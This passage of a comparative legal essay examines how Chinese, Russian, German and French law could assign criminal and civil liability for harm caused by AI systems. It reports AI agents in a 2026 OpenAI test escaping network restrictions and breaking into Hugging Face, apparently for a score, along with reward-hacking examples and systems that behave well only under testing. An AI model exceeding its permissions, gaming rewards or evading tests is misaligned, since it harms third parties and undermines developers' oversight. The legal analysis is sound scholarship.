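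Liu Yanhong makes the same objection, pointing out that repair technicians delete data, change programs and scrap devices every day without needing a criminal conviction first. Liu Xianquan's main reply is that lawmakers can create new penalties, as they did for companies. He adds that future robots may have human-like feelings and a sense of touch. However, any new penalty would still have to differ from the routine maintenance Liu Yanhong describes.

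*The Direction of Criminal Attribution in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an article in the Chinese journal *Oriental Law*, points out that if a robot were enough of a person to deserve punishment, reprogramming it would be like lobotomizing a human offender to change their personality, which modern criminal law forbids. So Liu Xianquan's penalties are just repairs unless the machine is a person, in which case the worst of them are barbaric. His proposals for limiting a robot's movement avoid this problem better than those for reprogramming it.

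The Japanese criminal lawyer Koki Nezu notes in *Trends in the Arguments for AI Responsibility* (2022) that a developer who sends a corrected program to every copy of a system also "punishes" the copies that have done nothing wrong. This is sensible engineering, but criminal law does not allow collective punishment.

### The Russian argument from inner experience

Russian law ties guilt closely to social danger. Under Article 25 of the code, a person acts with direct intent if they are aware that their conduct is socially dangerous, foresee its harmful consequences and want them. Lopashenko, Kobzeva and Rozhavsky (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Criminal Law Risks*, use this link to separate the question of danger from the question of guilt, which are often conflated in the Chinese dispute. They accept that a machine may engage in "socially dangerous activity" but deny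 that it can be guilty, because it has no inner experience of what it does.

Their examples include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch, and a chess robot that broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at a Moscow tournament in 2022. They also take Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence seriously, remarking that what most readers saw as science fiction in 2014 now sounds realistic. They accept the danger but think it cannot make the machine guilty. They argue that AI can analyse and compare information but cannot feel anything about a decision it has made.

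They would reconsider if someone built a system with biochemical reactions that scientists recognised as mental processes. Even then, as well as being able to feel, the machine would have to be aware of the character and degree of the social danger of its own conduct. Until then, they would hold developers and users responsible according to their fault, and they suggest banning AI that can modify its own program against its creators' will.

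Guilt does not obviously require feeling. A murderer who feels nothing about the victim is still guilty, because guilt under Article 25 depends on what he knew and wanted. One could answer that even the coldest murderer is conscious of what he is doing, and that there may be no one in the machine to be aware of anything. This is a better argument than the one from missing emotions, but biochemistry supports it only if nothing but living tissue can be conscious, which the paper assumes. The paper's account of the technology is also uneven. It wrongly states that developers follow the science-fiction author Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids robots to harm humans.

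### Free will as a German fiction

The German debate began from a different problem: German law blames offenders on the assumption that they could have acted otherwise, but nobody can prove that humans have free will. Eric Hilgendorf of the University of Würzburg takes this as a reason not to require free will of machines. *The Direction of Criminal Attribution* reports that he goes through the conditions for culpability, such as awareness of wrongdoing and the absence of an excuse, and finds that free will is not among them. For the state, human freedom is a necessary fiction. Legal concepts such as act, attribution and guilt are tools, so lawyers may extend them to autonomous machines if there is a practical need. He answers the objection that a machine does not "really" understand wrongdoing by saying that it is unclear what "really" means even for humans.

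Jan Joerden of the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt an der Oder replies that without freedom the words dignity, responsibility and guilt have no meaning. The law recognises a defendant as a subject by treating the defendant's act as free. Small children do not receive this recognition because their acts do not yet count as free. People follow rules because they decide to, and Joerden thinks nothing in a robot corresponds to that decision.

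The *Oriental Law* article agrees with Joerden, but for a different reason. It grants that free will may be a fiction, but argues that even a fiction needs a basis in social life. People constantly treat one another as free, such as when they make promises or resent a lie, and the law builds on that practice. People have no such practice with machines. This is a good answer to Hilgendorf, but it depends on people's habits, which could change.

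Karsten Gaede, a criminal lawyer in Hamburg whose 2019 book Nezu translates at length, thinks that a sufficiently advanced machine would deserve more than a fiction. He argues that being made by humans is no reason to deny rights to a self-aware, autonomous AI, since humans make children too. He calls such a denial "speciesism", an unfounded preference for one's own species. Gaede points out that Kant based dignity on rational autonomy and even considered how his theory might apply to beings from other planets. He concludes that a strong AI would have rights, and that it could be guilty if it could understand blame and respect the reason of others. It might feel no pain at losing its network access or freedom of movement, but it could understand the restriction and learn from it.

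Gaede can therefore answer Ye's point about emotion by saying that punishment might work as communication. But people might have to respect the decisions of the kind of machine Gaede describes. Nezu asks whether an owner would have to do so if a self-driving car refused to set off because it was tired that day. Joerden and Gaede agree that guilt belongs with freedom and dignity, but disagree over whether a machine could ever have them. Hilgendorf is the only one of the three whose view would allow a machine to be convicted without settling that question. The civil lawyer Gunther Teubner has proposed a limited legal status for software that does not require guilt.

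### Goals without consciousness

For alignment writers, the danger doesn't depend on any of this. A chess program pursues checkmate whether or not it is aware of the board. The Israeli criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy works with a similar idea. Courts cannot observe a defendant's intent directly, so they often infer it if the defendant foresaw a result as very likely and acted anyway. Hallevy, whose work Nezu also translates, argues that a chess program meets the same test because it calculates where each move leads and chooses the ones that bring it closer to winning. Nezu admits that this is hard to refute without casting doubt on how courts convict humans. But judges use the inference as evidence of a state of mind that they already believe humans have, and that belief would first need to be proved for a machine.

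Liu Xianquan's concern about machines acting "outside the program" partly overlaps with that of alignment writers, since both imagine a system doing things its makers did not want and could not stop. But they would interpret his examples differently. In the film *I, Robot* (2004), robots that must protect humans conclude that human wars will destroy humanity, so they lock people in their homes. Liu Xianquan thinks these robots have learned to think independently, while an alignment writer would say they are carrying out an instruction in a way their makers never intended. His other example is Norman, an experimental system that described things in a morbid way after researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained it on images and texts about death. He places the danger in the future, when such a system might acquire a will, but Norman already showed that training can produce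 unwelcome behavior in a system without one.

The early experiment with the robot claw is an even harder case for him. The claw only appeared to grasp the ball, which was what its training had rewarded. It had no will and had not departed from its program, so under his scheme it was weak AI, a tool. A far more powerful system with the same fault would also be a tool, however much harm it did.

It is also hard to say what "the program" of a trained model is. If it means the code and the numbers that training produced, no model ever acts outside it. If it means what the designers intended, many weak systems already act outside it, including the game agent that kept collecting useless keys. To avoid both results, Liu Xianquan has to rely on the other half of his definition, the system's own will, which nobody knows how to detect.

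The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would do surprisingly well on the rest of his test. Most of them recognised that the attack was unethical, and the few refusals suggest that control was possible. But they exceeded their permissions, apparently for a score, and it is not publicly known whether their training had rewarded this kind of conduct. Liu Xianquan would presumably class them as weak AI and therefore tools, although nobody at OpenAI wanted to use them against Hugging Face.

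The Russian scholars' description, dangerous activity without guilt, fits the agents better. Hilgendorf's approach might allow a court to go further and treat the agents' written remarks about ethics as awareness of wrongdoing, although such remarks do not reliably show what caused a model's behaviour. The court would then have to decide whom to convict. Such agents are often copies of one model, so a sentence of reprogramming would affect those that refused as well as those that attacked. Convicting the AI would also let the developer blame it, a defence that California's new law rules out. For now, Russian and Chinese courts would have to look for guilt among the people who built and tested the system, and perhaps none of them foresaw what it would do.

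## The guilt of developers when behaviour could not be foreseen

If a machine cannot be guilty, a prosecutor has to prove what the people behind it knew and wanted, or what they should have known. Suppose a delivery robot that learns its routes from experience runs over a pedestrian. A developer who trained it to hit that pedestrian acted with *direct intent*. One who knew that it might hit somebody and accepted this acted with *indirect intent*. *Recklessness*, the usual translation of a Russian term closer to "thoughtlessness", covers a developer who saw the danger but trusted without good reason that something, such as a warning beep, would prevent it. *Negligence* covers one who never thought of the danger but could and should have.

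Russian, Chinese and German law all distinguish these states of mind in roughly this way, although German lawyers classify the last two as conscious and unconscious negligence. Under all three, a developer who could not have foreseen the harm is not guilty.

French law makes it harder to convict individuals who cause harm only indirectly, as developers usually do. Since 2000, they have been guilty of a negligence offence only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave danger they could not have been unaware of. A company can be convicted for ordinary carelessness.

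### Foreseeing what?

Recklessness requires actual foresight, and negligence requires the ability to foresee. Lopashenko and Kobzeva, of the Saratov State Law Academy, and Rozhavsky argue that AI weakens both as grounds for guilt. A developer can always foresee that a learning system might do some kind of harm at some point, but they consider such abstract foresight a practically illusory basis for recklessness. In negligence cases, a court would usually have no firm grounds for deciding what the developer should and could have foreseen. They want scholars to redefine both forms of guilt for AI but don't offer definitions themselves.

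Whether a developer could have foreseen a harm depends largely on how precisely the law describes it. German courts require that the defendant could have foreseen the result and the essential course of events, but not every detail. A driver who speeds through a village need not foresee which child will run into the road. This rule works for cars because everyone knows what speeding cars do. Hardly anyone could have predicted that AI agents would attack Hugging Face to find out how a scorer worked, but it was much easier to predict that agents trained to break into computers might get onto the internet and break into computers they weren't supposed to.

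### Four ways AI can cause harm

The Saratov scholars sort the cases using a list by Khisamova and Begishev (2019). Somebody may have made a mistake when creating the system, or unlawfully accessed and altered its program. A self-learning system may have made a harmful decision of its own, or criminals may have created the system to do harm.

Altering a driverless car's software to cause a crash is an intentional crime, and so is building a drone to kill someone. An engineer who forgot to test the brakes may have been negligent. Only harm caused by the system's own learned decision resembles the problem of misaligned goals, because the system is then pursuing a goal that neither its makers nor an intruder chose.

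However, learned decisions are hard to separate from design errors. A court could call it a design error to reward the robot claw for how its grasp looked, or to train the game agent only in levels where keys were scarce. With hindsight, a court can trace almost any learned behaviour to some training choice. It would then have to decide whether a careful developer would have chosen differently at the time.

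Lopashenko and her co-authors would ask computer experts why the system treated the harmful step as permissible. If the code contained an error, the developer would be responsible for supplying an unsafe product. Anyone who had deliberately written harmful code or trained the system to do harm would be guilty of an intentional crime. Neither case covers a model that picked up the behaviour in ordinary training.

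### Banning self-modifying AI

The Saratov scholars' proposed ban would make it a crime to create an AI program that can develop itself further without or against its developers' will. In the body of their article they say only that such a duty deserves separate study, but in their conclusions they call for the ban outright. The ban would avoid much of the problem of foresight, because guilt would depend on the decision to build the program and not on what the program later did.

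The article cites Bostrom's prediction that human-level AI would quickly, even explosively, lead to superintelligence. Alignment writers worry about self-improvement because a system that redesigns itself or its successor may outgrow the safeguards built for the earlier version. But developers may well want this improvement. A company that told its best model to design the next one would be acting according to its own will, so the ban would not apply.

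The ban could also cover too much. Any agent that can write software and run commands might be able to alter its own program if it gained access, so a strict court could outlaw most capable coding agents. The scholars would still allow learning, which they distinguish from rewriting code, but further training can completely change a modern model's behaviour without altering its code. A system also does not have to modify itself to be dangerous, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to.

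### Making companies criminally liable

The same article calls for criminal liability for companies that develop AI, which Russian law does not currently allow. One argument is that each engineer may know only part of a system, while the company as a whole has enough information to see the danger.

Whether prosecuting the company would help depends on how the law decides that a company is at fault. French courts must normally trace the offence to the company's governing bodies or representatives, so a prosecutor still needs evidence of what somebody senior did or failed to do. If a company can instead be at fault for organising its work carelessly, a court can take into account warnings that never reached the right person. Neither approach makes a company guilty of harm that nobody there could have foreseen.

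### China: compliance and remote control

Yu Chong of the China University of Political Science and Law wants to establish what developers must do before anything goes wrong. Yu argues in *The Criminal-Law Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Criminal Compliance* (2019) that scholars who debate the guilt of robots overlook data and algorithms, and that criminal law should judge the developers' conduct. The longer a learning system is in use, the less control people have over it and the harder it is to prove anyone's fault.

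Yu's solution is the *criminal compliance programme*, a company's internal system for finding, assessing and removing the risk that its work will lead to crime. An AI company would check training data, test models and review their ethics before release, monitor them afterwards and keep records. Senior managers would be responsible for the programme, and staff could report problems anonymously. A company that had put an effective programme into practice would receive a lighter penalty or none. One that knew of unlawful conduct and failed to act when it could have prevented the harm might be guilty by omission. In 2020, Chinese prosecutors began testing a related idea by offering leniency to some companies that reformed their compliance.

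With such a programme, a court can ask whether the developer did the required checks, which is easier to answer than whether the developer should have foreseen a particular failure. But Yu assumes that algorithms can be made explainable, citing a 2018 tool from Google researchers for visualising what happens inside a neural network. Yu also makes explainability a duty, and if courts took that literally, hardly any company could lawfully run a large language model. The programme doesn't cover anything that remains uncontrollable despite these requirements, which excludes much of what worries alignment writers.

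Huang Chenchen (2020), in *On Producers' Criminal Liability of Defective Products for Artificial Intelligence*, concentrates on what happens after a product is sold. Chinese law punishes producers who knowingly make products that fail safety standards, but it has no matching offence for negligence, and few standards for AI existed in 2020. Huang therefore relies on liability for omissions. The maker of a self-driving car can still reach its software through a central server after sale, whereas the maker of an ordinary car loses physical control of it and can only influence what the buyer knows about its defects. Huang argues that this continuing control creates a duty to disable a defective system remotely and repair it, in addition to the usual warnings and recalls. Producers would also have to install improvements as technology advances, even if they had found no defect.

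Huang's main example is the fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, when the car's automated driving system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Nobody could see exactly how the system had reached its decision. Huang borrows a theory that Japanese lawyers developed for food, medicine and pollution cases. Under this theory, a court may accept a causal link if statistics make it highly probable, even if scientists cannot explain the mechanism. Tesla later sent an improved algorithm to its other cars, and Huang would require this kind of repair.

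A producer is not guilty if nobody could have found the defect with the technology of the time. Once the defect becomes discoverable, the producer must act and is responsible for further harm if it doesn't. This is a sensible way to treat learning systems, because it doesn't require developers to predict everything. But it depends on the company running the model on its own server. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot switch off the copies, so under Huang's theory it loses the control that creates the duty. It would then have fewer duties because it had made its model harder to stop. A court could avoid that result by asking whether publishing the model was careless.

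### Germany: how much risk is allowed?

German lawyers deal with these cases under *criminal product responsibility*, which applies the ordinary offences of negligent killing and negligent bodily injury to people who make and sell products. The leading case is the Federal Court of Justice's leather-spray judgment of 1990. Customers had reported breathing problems after using a spray, but the company's managers decided against a recall. The court held them criminally responsible for later injuries, even though nobody had identified the harmful ingredient. Ibold (2024) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht* ("Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law") that the harm counted as unforeseeable until the first complaints arrived.

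The companion idea is *permitted risk*. The law allows road traffic even though it is certain to kill people, because society benefits from it. A driver who follows the rules is therefore not negligent, even if someone gets hurt. Ibold argues that the European Union's AI Act can help courts decide which AI risks are permitted, but only through its safety rules. Breaking a rule that exists only to make responsibility easier to establish afterwards should not count as negligence towards the victim. Where no rule settles the matter, a court must weigh the benefits against the danger.

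Ibold does not think AI products are generally more dangerous than others, but she thinks their risks will remain harder to predict. Developers therefore have a greater duty to collect information about risks, and must update their products. Like Huang, she points out that developers can often still update a product after selling it.

Ibold is less optimistic about convicting individuals, because of what she calls the "problem of many hands". Senior managers must organise the company so that information about dangers reaches the right people. But employees must be able to rely on colleagues with different expertise, and a court cannot blame them for what they neither had to know nor could have known in their jobs. The prosecutor must also prove that proper care would have prevented the injury, which is difficult if nobody understands how the system works. Some German scholars would require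 proof only that the carelessness increased the risk. Ibold agrees this would be effective but rejects it as an illegitimate interpretation of the law.

She also rejects criminal liability without fault, as incompatible with the principle of guilt. She would rather impose regulatory fines on companies, as European competition law does, and not let them use uncertainties that arose within their own organisation as an excuse. Such a fine does not express the blame of a criminal conviction, so authorities can fine a company even where no individual is guilty. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for large fines on companies.

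### Legal commentary on the incidents of 2026

In Russia, the lawyer Yury Zhdanov argued in September that final responsibility should lie with developers. Life.ru's *Who Is to Blame and What Is to Be Done?* (2026) reports that he considers product-quality law insufficient for autonomous systems and thinks no model should have any possibility of committing or assisting a crime. He cites American lawsuits over suicides and a criminal investigation in Florida into advice that ChatGPT gave to a gunman. No developer could meet his standard, since a model that can explain chemistry or write software can also help a criminal. Applied literally, it would punish developers who were not at fault, which Article 5 of the Russian Criminal Code forbids.

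Aleksandr Volevodz, head of the criminal law department at MGIMO, a Moscow university, described neural networks in November as a means of preparing crimes and as a target of other people's attacks (RAPSI, *AI Has Become Not Only a Tool of Fraudsters but Also a Target of Attack*, 2026), but neither description covers the July break-in.

Ifeng's *Who Should Bear Legal Responsibility After Models from OpenAI and Others Attack?* (2026) relays interviews by the American technology site TechCrunch to Chinese readers. The main American hacking law requires an intention to enter a computer without permission. The lawyer Ahmed Ghappour said that an AI agent is not a person and is unlike an employee, so victims would probably fail to show that the model "intended" to break in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, did not want to sue OpenAI but thought that the law should hold companies to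 account for their mistakes. A similar difficulty would arise in German and Chinese law, where the main offences of unauthorised access also require a person's intent.

### Did earlier warnings make the break-in foreseeable?

OpenAI had several chances to notice the danger before July. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI Publishes Its Full Report on the Hugging Face Intrusion* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May and their first escape from the test's network restrictions to 26 May. On 4 July their activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it two days later and restarted the test on 7 July. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, also found evidence that agents had broken into two Hugging Face user accounts on 13 May. *OpenAI's AI Agents Were Apparently Probing Hugging Face in May* (Li Jia, 2026) reports his view that the company might have prevented the larger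 attack if it had noticed this in time. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May events, and has conceded that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

An attack of this general kind was probably foreseeable to OpenAI by 7 July under the reasoning of the leather-spray case, even if nobody had predicted its target. It is harder to call any one person negligent, because the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what one team had seen in May. A court following Ibold's approach would ask who was responsible for passing on such warnings. Under Yu's approach, the company's failure to run its monitoring system on the test would count heavily against it.

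Even so, a German court could hardly convict anyone, because negligence is a crime there when it kills or injures people, but not when it only leads to a computer intrusion. If the agents had disabled a hospital's systems and a patient had died, an offence of negligent killing could have applied in all four countries.

A repeat of the July events would be much easier to foresee. Anthropic, another leading AI company, has also admitted that its models broke into outside companies during tests. A developer with a duty to collect information about risks could hardly claim to have missed these incidents. But foreseeability alone would not make the developer guilty. If it had cut off internet access, monitored the agents and tested its safeguards, a German court might find that it had stayed within the permitted risk even if the agents escaped again.

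It is less clear whether warnings from alignment researchers could play the same role. Bostrom's theses are too general to show that a developer should have foreseen a particular accident. Experiments on a company's own models are more like customer complaints, because they show what a specific product tends to do. A company might then avoid testing so that it could plead ignorance, but a duty to collect information would defeat that excuse.

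Waiting for the first complaints could work for leather spray because the company could still recall the cans. It would not work for the severe loss of control that alignment writers fear, which is why Lapshin wanted to punish the development of systems that could cause it.

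## Russian liability for activities people cannot fully control

Under Article 1079 of the Russian Civil Code, anyone whose activity creates increased danger for others must pay for the harm it causes, even if nobody was at fault. The victim does not have to prove that somebody foresaw the harm or should have foreseen it, as criminal guilt requires. The code's examples include vehicles, machinery, high-voltage electricity, atomic energy, explosives, strong poisons and building work, and the list is not exhaustive. Soviet Russia's civil code of 1922 had an earlier version of the rule, which named railways, trams, factories, dealers in flammable goods and keepers of wild animals.

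The ordinary rule, in Article 1064, lets people who cause harm avoid paying if they prove they were not at fault. Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian because of a flaw that no inspection would have revealed. Under Article 1064, the company running the robot could probably prove it was not at fault. Under Article 1079, it would be liable anyway unless it showed that the accident was due to force majeure or that the pedestrian meant to be hit. Gross carelessness by the pedestrian could reduce the damages. The company could also try to recover what it paid from a manufacturer who was at fault.

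Russian lawyers call an activity that people cannot fully control a *source of increased danger*. Its "owner" is whoever lawfully holds and uses the dangerous thing, including someone who rents it. In *Legal Models of Liability for Harm Caused by AI Systems* (2025), Selivanova and Sarkisian, two civil lawyers in Rostov-on-Don, cite a Russian textbook that justifies holding the owner liable on the grounds that the owner knowingly chose an activity in which harm is always possible.

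### What "full control" means

The code doesn't explain what makes an activity a source of increased danger, but the Supreme Court did in paragraph 18 of its Resolution No. 1 of 26 January 2010, which guides the lower courts. The term covers any activity that makes harm more likely "because of the impossibility of full control over it by a human". It also covers using, transporting or storing objects and substances with the same properties.

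Courts may recognise sources of increased danger that the code doesn't list, but the harm must come from the source's dangerous properties. The resolution gives the example of a passenger who opens the door of a parked car and injures a passer-by. The ordinary rule applies because the injury doesn't come from the properties that make a moving car dangerous.

Of the legal concepts compared here, the Russian "source of increased danger" is the closest in wording to loss of control, but it concerns activities that people cannot fully control. A driver can steer and brake, and can nearly always stop the car, but can't rule out ice or a burst tyre. A car in normal traffic is therefore the standard example of a source of increased danger, even though it is under control in the alignment writers' sense, because somebody can reliably direct and stop it. Incomplete control is also a permanent feature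 of an activity, whereas loss of control is an event, so a nuclear power station is a source of increased danger even when it is running normally.

Paragraph 18 also applies regardless of why control is incomplete. Petrol is hard to control because of its chemistry, while an AI system might be hard to control because it pursues a goal that correction would interfere with. Covering both cases helps victims, who don't have to show that a system had a will or that anyone could have predicted its behaviour. But it gives little guidance on precautions, which depend on the cause. More testing makes an unpredictable machine safer, but it may not help with a system that recognises tests and behaves well during them.

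Another part of Article 1079 fits the alignment writers' scenario better than paragraph 18 does. An owner who loses a dangerous thing through other people's unlawful acts is not liable for harm it causes afterwards, unless the owner was also at fault, for example by guarding it badly. If thieves stole a model and used it for fraud, the thieves would be liable. But if a model copied itself onto a stranger's servers, no other person would have taken it, and Russian law doesn't treat an AI as a person. On a plain reading, the developer would therefore remain liable for a system it could no longer stop.

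### Should running an AI system count?

Selivanova and Sarkisian argue that strict liability should apply to AI because it could do colossal harm in healthcare, energy, transport and government, and because people can't fully control it. They say its architecture is complex and some of its weaknesses, such as inventing facts, can't be removed. They report that this is the most common view among Russian scholars who favour strict liability. The argument follows the wording of paragraph 18 closely, but its point about control would also apply to a program that recommends films, since nobody fully controls that either.

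They narrow the claim when discussing particular systems. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones can injure people directly, so strict liability suits them. Systems that recommend, diagnose or generate text can, in their view, cause harm only indirectly, through the people who rely on them. For these systems, they would presume the developer or operator to be at fault unless it proves otherwise.

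AI agents don't fit either group. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no bodies, but they did the damage directly, without a human acting on their advice. If Russian law applied, Hugging Face would have a good argument that OpenAI's test was a source of increased danger, because the company was running models that were trained to break into computers and had their usual safeguards removed. Hugging Face would then need to prove its losses and their cause, but not which manager had known about the earlier warnings. A prosecutor would need to prove far more. No Russian court has yet decided such a case.

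Identifying the owner is also difficult, because possession is a concept for physical things and several companies may hold rights in different parts of one AI system. Selivanova and Sarkisian like the idea of making whoever has the most control pay, but expect courts will often be unable to identify that person. They would therefore make those who maintain a system and those who use it jointly liable, so that the victim could claim the whole sum from either.

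### Owner or developer?

Osman Izhaev and Dmitry Kuteynikov of Tyumen State University think Article 1079 makes the wrong person pay. In *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Non-Contractual Civil Liability* (2024), they accept that courts could already treat driverless cars, drones and surgical robots as sources of increased danger. But they argue that the owner of such a machine is only a user, and that its safety depends mostly on the developer. Liability can't encourage owners to make a system safer if they have no influence over its safety, and it may discourage them from buying one.

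Their objection about incentives is only partly right. The owner of a delivery robot can't rewrite its software, but can decide whether to send it past a school when lessons end. Strict liability gives owners a reason to consider where and how much they use a dangerous machine, even if they can't improve it. Owners can also refuse to buy from a developer with a bad record.

Izhaev and Kuteynikov would instead grade liability by risk, as the EU's AI Act grades its safety rules. Developers of systems with unacceptable or high risk would be strictly liable, and low-risk systems would fall under the ordinary fault rule. The law would ban systems with unacceptable risk, but a developer who built one anyway would still have to compensate anyone it harmed. Izhaev and Kuteynikov argue that developers need a stronger incentive, citing interviews with 27 engineers and academics in the AI industry,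 most of whom thought that following their organisation's guidelines on responsible AI was somebody else's job.

The weak point is their treatment of general-purpose models, the kind that worries alignment writers most. These models would count as low-risk until somebody adapted them for a high-risk product. A court could then hold either the original developer or the company that adapted the model liable. This makes sense if the danger comes from how a model is used, since the same model can write birthday cards or help to run a hospital, but less sense if it comes from what the model can do and which goals it pursues. A developer testing its strongest model internally hasn't put it into any product, so the lenient rule might apply to the kind of test that went wrong in July.

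Russian law already allows some claims against developers. A consumer injured by a defective product can sue either the seller or the manufacturer, and neither can avoid liability by showing that science could not have revealed the defect at the time. But Selivanova and Sarkisian point out that this strict rule applies only to goods and services bought for personal use, while companies buy most AI systems for commercial purposes.

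### Can uncontrollability be an excuse?

A rival theory treats an AI system's deviant behaviour as force majeure, an extraordinary event that nobody could have prevented, like an earthquake. If courts accepted this theory, the owner would owe nothing, since force majeure is a defence under Article 1079. Selivanova and Sarkisian would allow the defence only in rare cases, where the defendant proves that the event was abnormal and did not result from mistakes in development or operation. Invented facts from a chatbot with a known error rate are an ordinary business risk, and only behaviour outside the acceptable range of error might qualify as force majeure.

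Even this defence goes too far. Article 1079 makes owners liable because they can't fully control their activities. If that lack of control also excused them, they would escape liability in the cases the rule exists to cover. The defence would protect a developer most when its model did something nobody had imagined.

Dmitry Kazantsev, of Russia's Chamber of Commerce and Industry, rejects the theory for a different reason. In *Legal Mechanisms for Distributing the Responsibility for the Harm Caused by Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), he argues that people can influence things they don't fully understand. Most drivers have only a vague idea of how their car works, but they are still responsible for how they drive it. He also rejects a complete ban on AI, which he compares to banning cars and planes because they crash.

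One of Kazantsev's examples could come from an alignment paper. An algorithm has to decide whether to release water from an overfull reservoir, compares the economic costs of each option, and concludes that flooding the village below is worthwhile. Telling it never to harm humans doesn't solve the problem, because it may protect one person by harming another. Alignment writers would say that somebody gave the system the wrong objective. Kazantsev concludes that a human should make decisions that affect people's basic rights wherever possible, but he admits that this is impossible for systems meant to work autonomously, such as robotaxis and microsurgery robots.

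For those cases, Kazantsev proposes a table that matches seven kinds of AI system with seven possible defendants. A court would consider the parties listed for that kind of system in order, asking whether each was at fault. It would start with the customer who commissioned the system, then the developer, then the owner, for systems that threaten life and health, and with the owner for general-purpose systems. Liability without fault would apply only if the court could not establish that anyone was at fault.

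Kazantsev doesn't explain the ranking in any detail, and he places regulators before users in some rows and after them in others. More seriously, his scheme brings back the inquiry into fault that Article 1079 spares the victim. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi can now sue its owner and leave the companies to argue about fault afterwards, whereas under Kazantsev's scheme fault would have to be settled first.

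### Highly dangerous activities in China

China's Civil Code has a similar general rule. Article 1236 makes anyone who carries out highly dangerous operations liable for the harm they cause, regardless of fault. The next four articles cover particular dangers: nuclear accidents (1237); civil aircraft (1238); explosive, highly toxic, radioactive and similar substances (1239); and work at height, high voltage, underground excavation and high-speed rail transport (1240). The defences differ by danger. Force majeure excuses someone who keeps explosives or runs a high-speed railway, for instance, but an aircraft operator escapes liability only if the victim caused the harm intentionally.

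None of these articles defines danger by a lack of human control, so the analogy with AI is less obvious than in Russia. Ordinary cars also fall under separate traffic rules. Wang Liming of Renmin University, one of China's best-known civil lawyers, argued in 2010 that the general rule could cover new dangers that the law did not list. But in 2023 he favoured fault liability for generative AI, partly to avoid holding back the industry. Some Chinese scholars have suggested applying the rule on highly dangerous activities to driverless cars or autonomous robots, but most of the debate is about product liability, traffic law and fault.

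In Russia, limited control over an activity is a reason for strict liability, but the Hangzhou Internet Court treated it as a reason against strict liability in a case reported in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court applied fault liability and dismissed his claim, reasoning in part that generated text is not usually highly dangerous and that the provider has only a limited ability to foresee and control it.

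German strict liability applies to dangers that statutes name one by one, and the French rule covers things in someone's custody, so neither has an equivalent of paragraph 18.

### The Russian AI law of 2026

The draft of Russia's first general law on AI, which the digital ministry published on 18 March 2026, would have made everyone involved liable in proportion to their fault. According to the law firm KKMP's *Digital Ministry Presents Bill on Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers, operators and service owners would be liable for an unlawful result if they knew or should have known that it was possible, unless they proved that they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent it. Operators and users would not be liable for harm from hidden defects. An operator who had compensated a victim could recover the money from the developer only by proving that the harm arose solely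 from defects that existed at handover and could not have been found with reasonable care.

Another rule in the draft came close to the alignment writers' concerns. An operator who discovered a threat to life, health, property, the environment or state security would have had to suspend the system immediately. *The AI Law in Russia* (2026), by the law firm BGP, lists this among the operator's duties, alongside keeping records of incidents. The rule would have helped only while the operator could still switch the system off.

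The president's council on the codification of civil law reviews bills that affect the Civil Code. It objected that some of the draft's provisions contradicted the code and undermined the foundations of copyright, as the law firm Denuo reports in *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Denuo doesn't link the first objection to a particular article, but the liability rules are an obvious candidate. If a hidden defect made a driverless lorry crash, Article 1079 would make its operator pay, while the draft would have excused the operator. The victim would then have had to sue the developer, who could argue that it had taken every possible measure.

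On 8 July the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a much shorter law with no liability provisions. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that legislators left responsibility for AI results to later subordinate acts. Such acts can change little, because under Article 3 of the Civil Code a government regulation may not contradict the code. Removing the draft's rules therefore probably helped victims, who can still rely on Article 1079.

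President Putin signed the law in July, and its main provisions took effect on 1 September. Its 13 articles apply only to large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The law's main purpose is to support Russian developers. It creates two privileged categories of model, "sovereign" models, built entirely from Russian components, and "national" models, which may use foreign open-source ones. Both must comply with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values" (Goncharuk, *Putin Signs Framework Law on Regulating AI*, 2026). Their developers must take measures to keep the models secure, document their limits, and set rules for using, updating and retiring them.

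The law defines a large model partly by its purpose of making decisions or forecasts "in accordance with objectives defined by a human", as translated in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026). This definition presupposes that a model's objectives are the ones people gave it, which alignment writers doubt developers can ensure. A court would still be unlikely to conclude that a misaligned model was outside the law.

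Pavel Krasheninnikov, who co-chairs the codification council, has called the law only the beginning. So far the council has concentrated on copyright, and in November it proposed adding rules to the Civil Code on training models with other people's works (Vedomosti's *Codification Council Proposes Writing Neural-Network Training into the Civil Code*, 2026). Liability came up at a conference in Kazan on 31 October, where experts proposed compulsory insurance for owners of AI systems (legal publisher Garant's *Experts Propose Compulsory Insurance for Owners of AI Systems*, 2026).

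### What compensation cannot cover

Article 1079 lets people do things they can't fully control as long as they pay for the harm. This works because accidents are usually limited. Afterward, the victim or the victim's family can sue, the owner or an insurer can pay, and a court can enforce its judgment. Alignment writers fear a loss of control after which some or all of these conditions would no longer hold.

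Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent damage that would exceed its assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose that an AI company's activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing 1,000 billion roubles of damage. The expected loss is 100 million roubles a year. But if the company has assets of 50 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected payout is only 5 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for 20 million a year would cost far less than the expected damage to society, but it would cost the company four times as much as it saved in expected compensation.

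Compulsory insurance would help if the cover were large enough. An insurer liable for the full 1,000 billion would have to charge at least 100 million a year, and would have good reason to demand the safeguard. But Selivanova and Sarkisian concede that the scale of possible damage limits what insurers can cover. They suggest adding a compensation fund, paid for by AI companies that belong to a self-regulating association.

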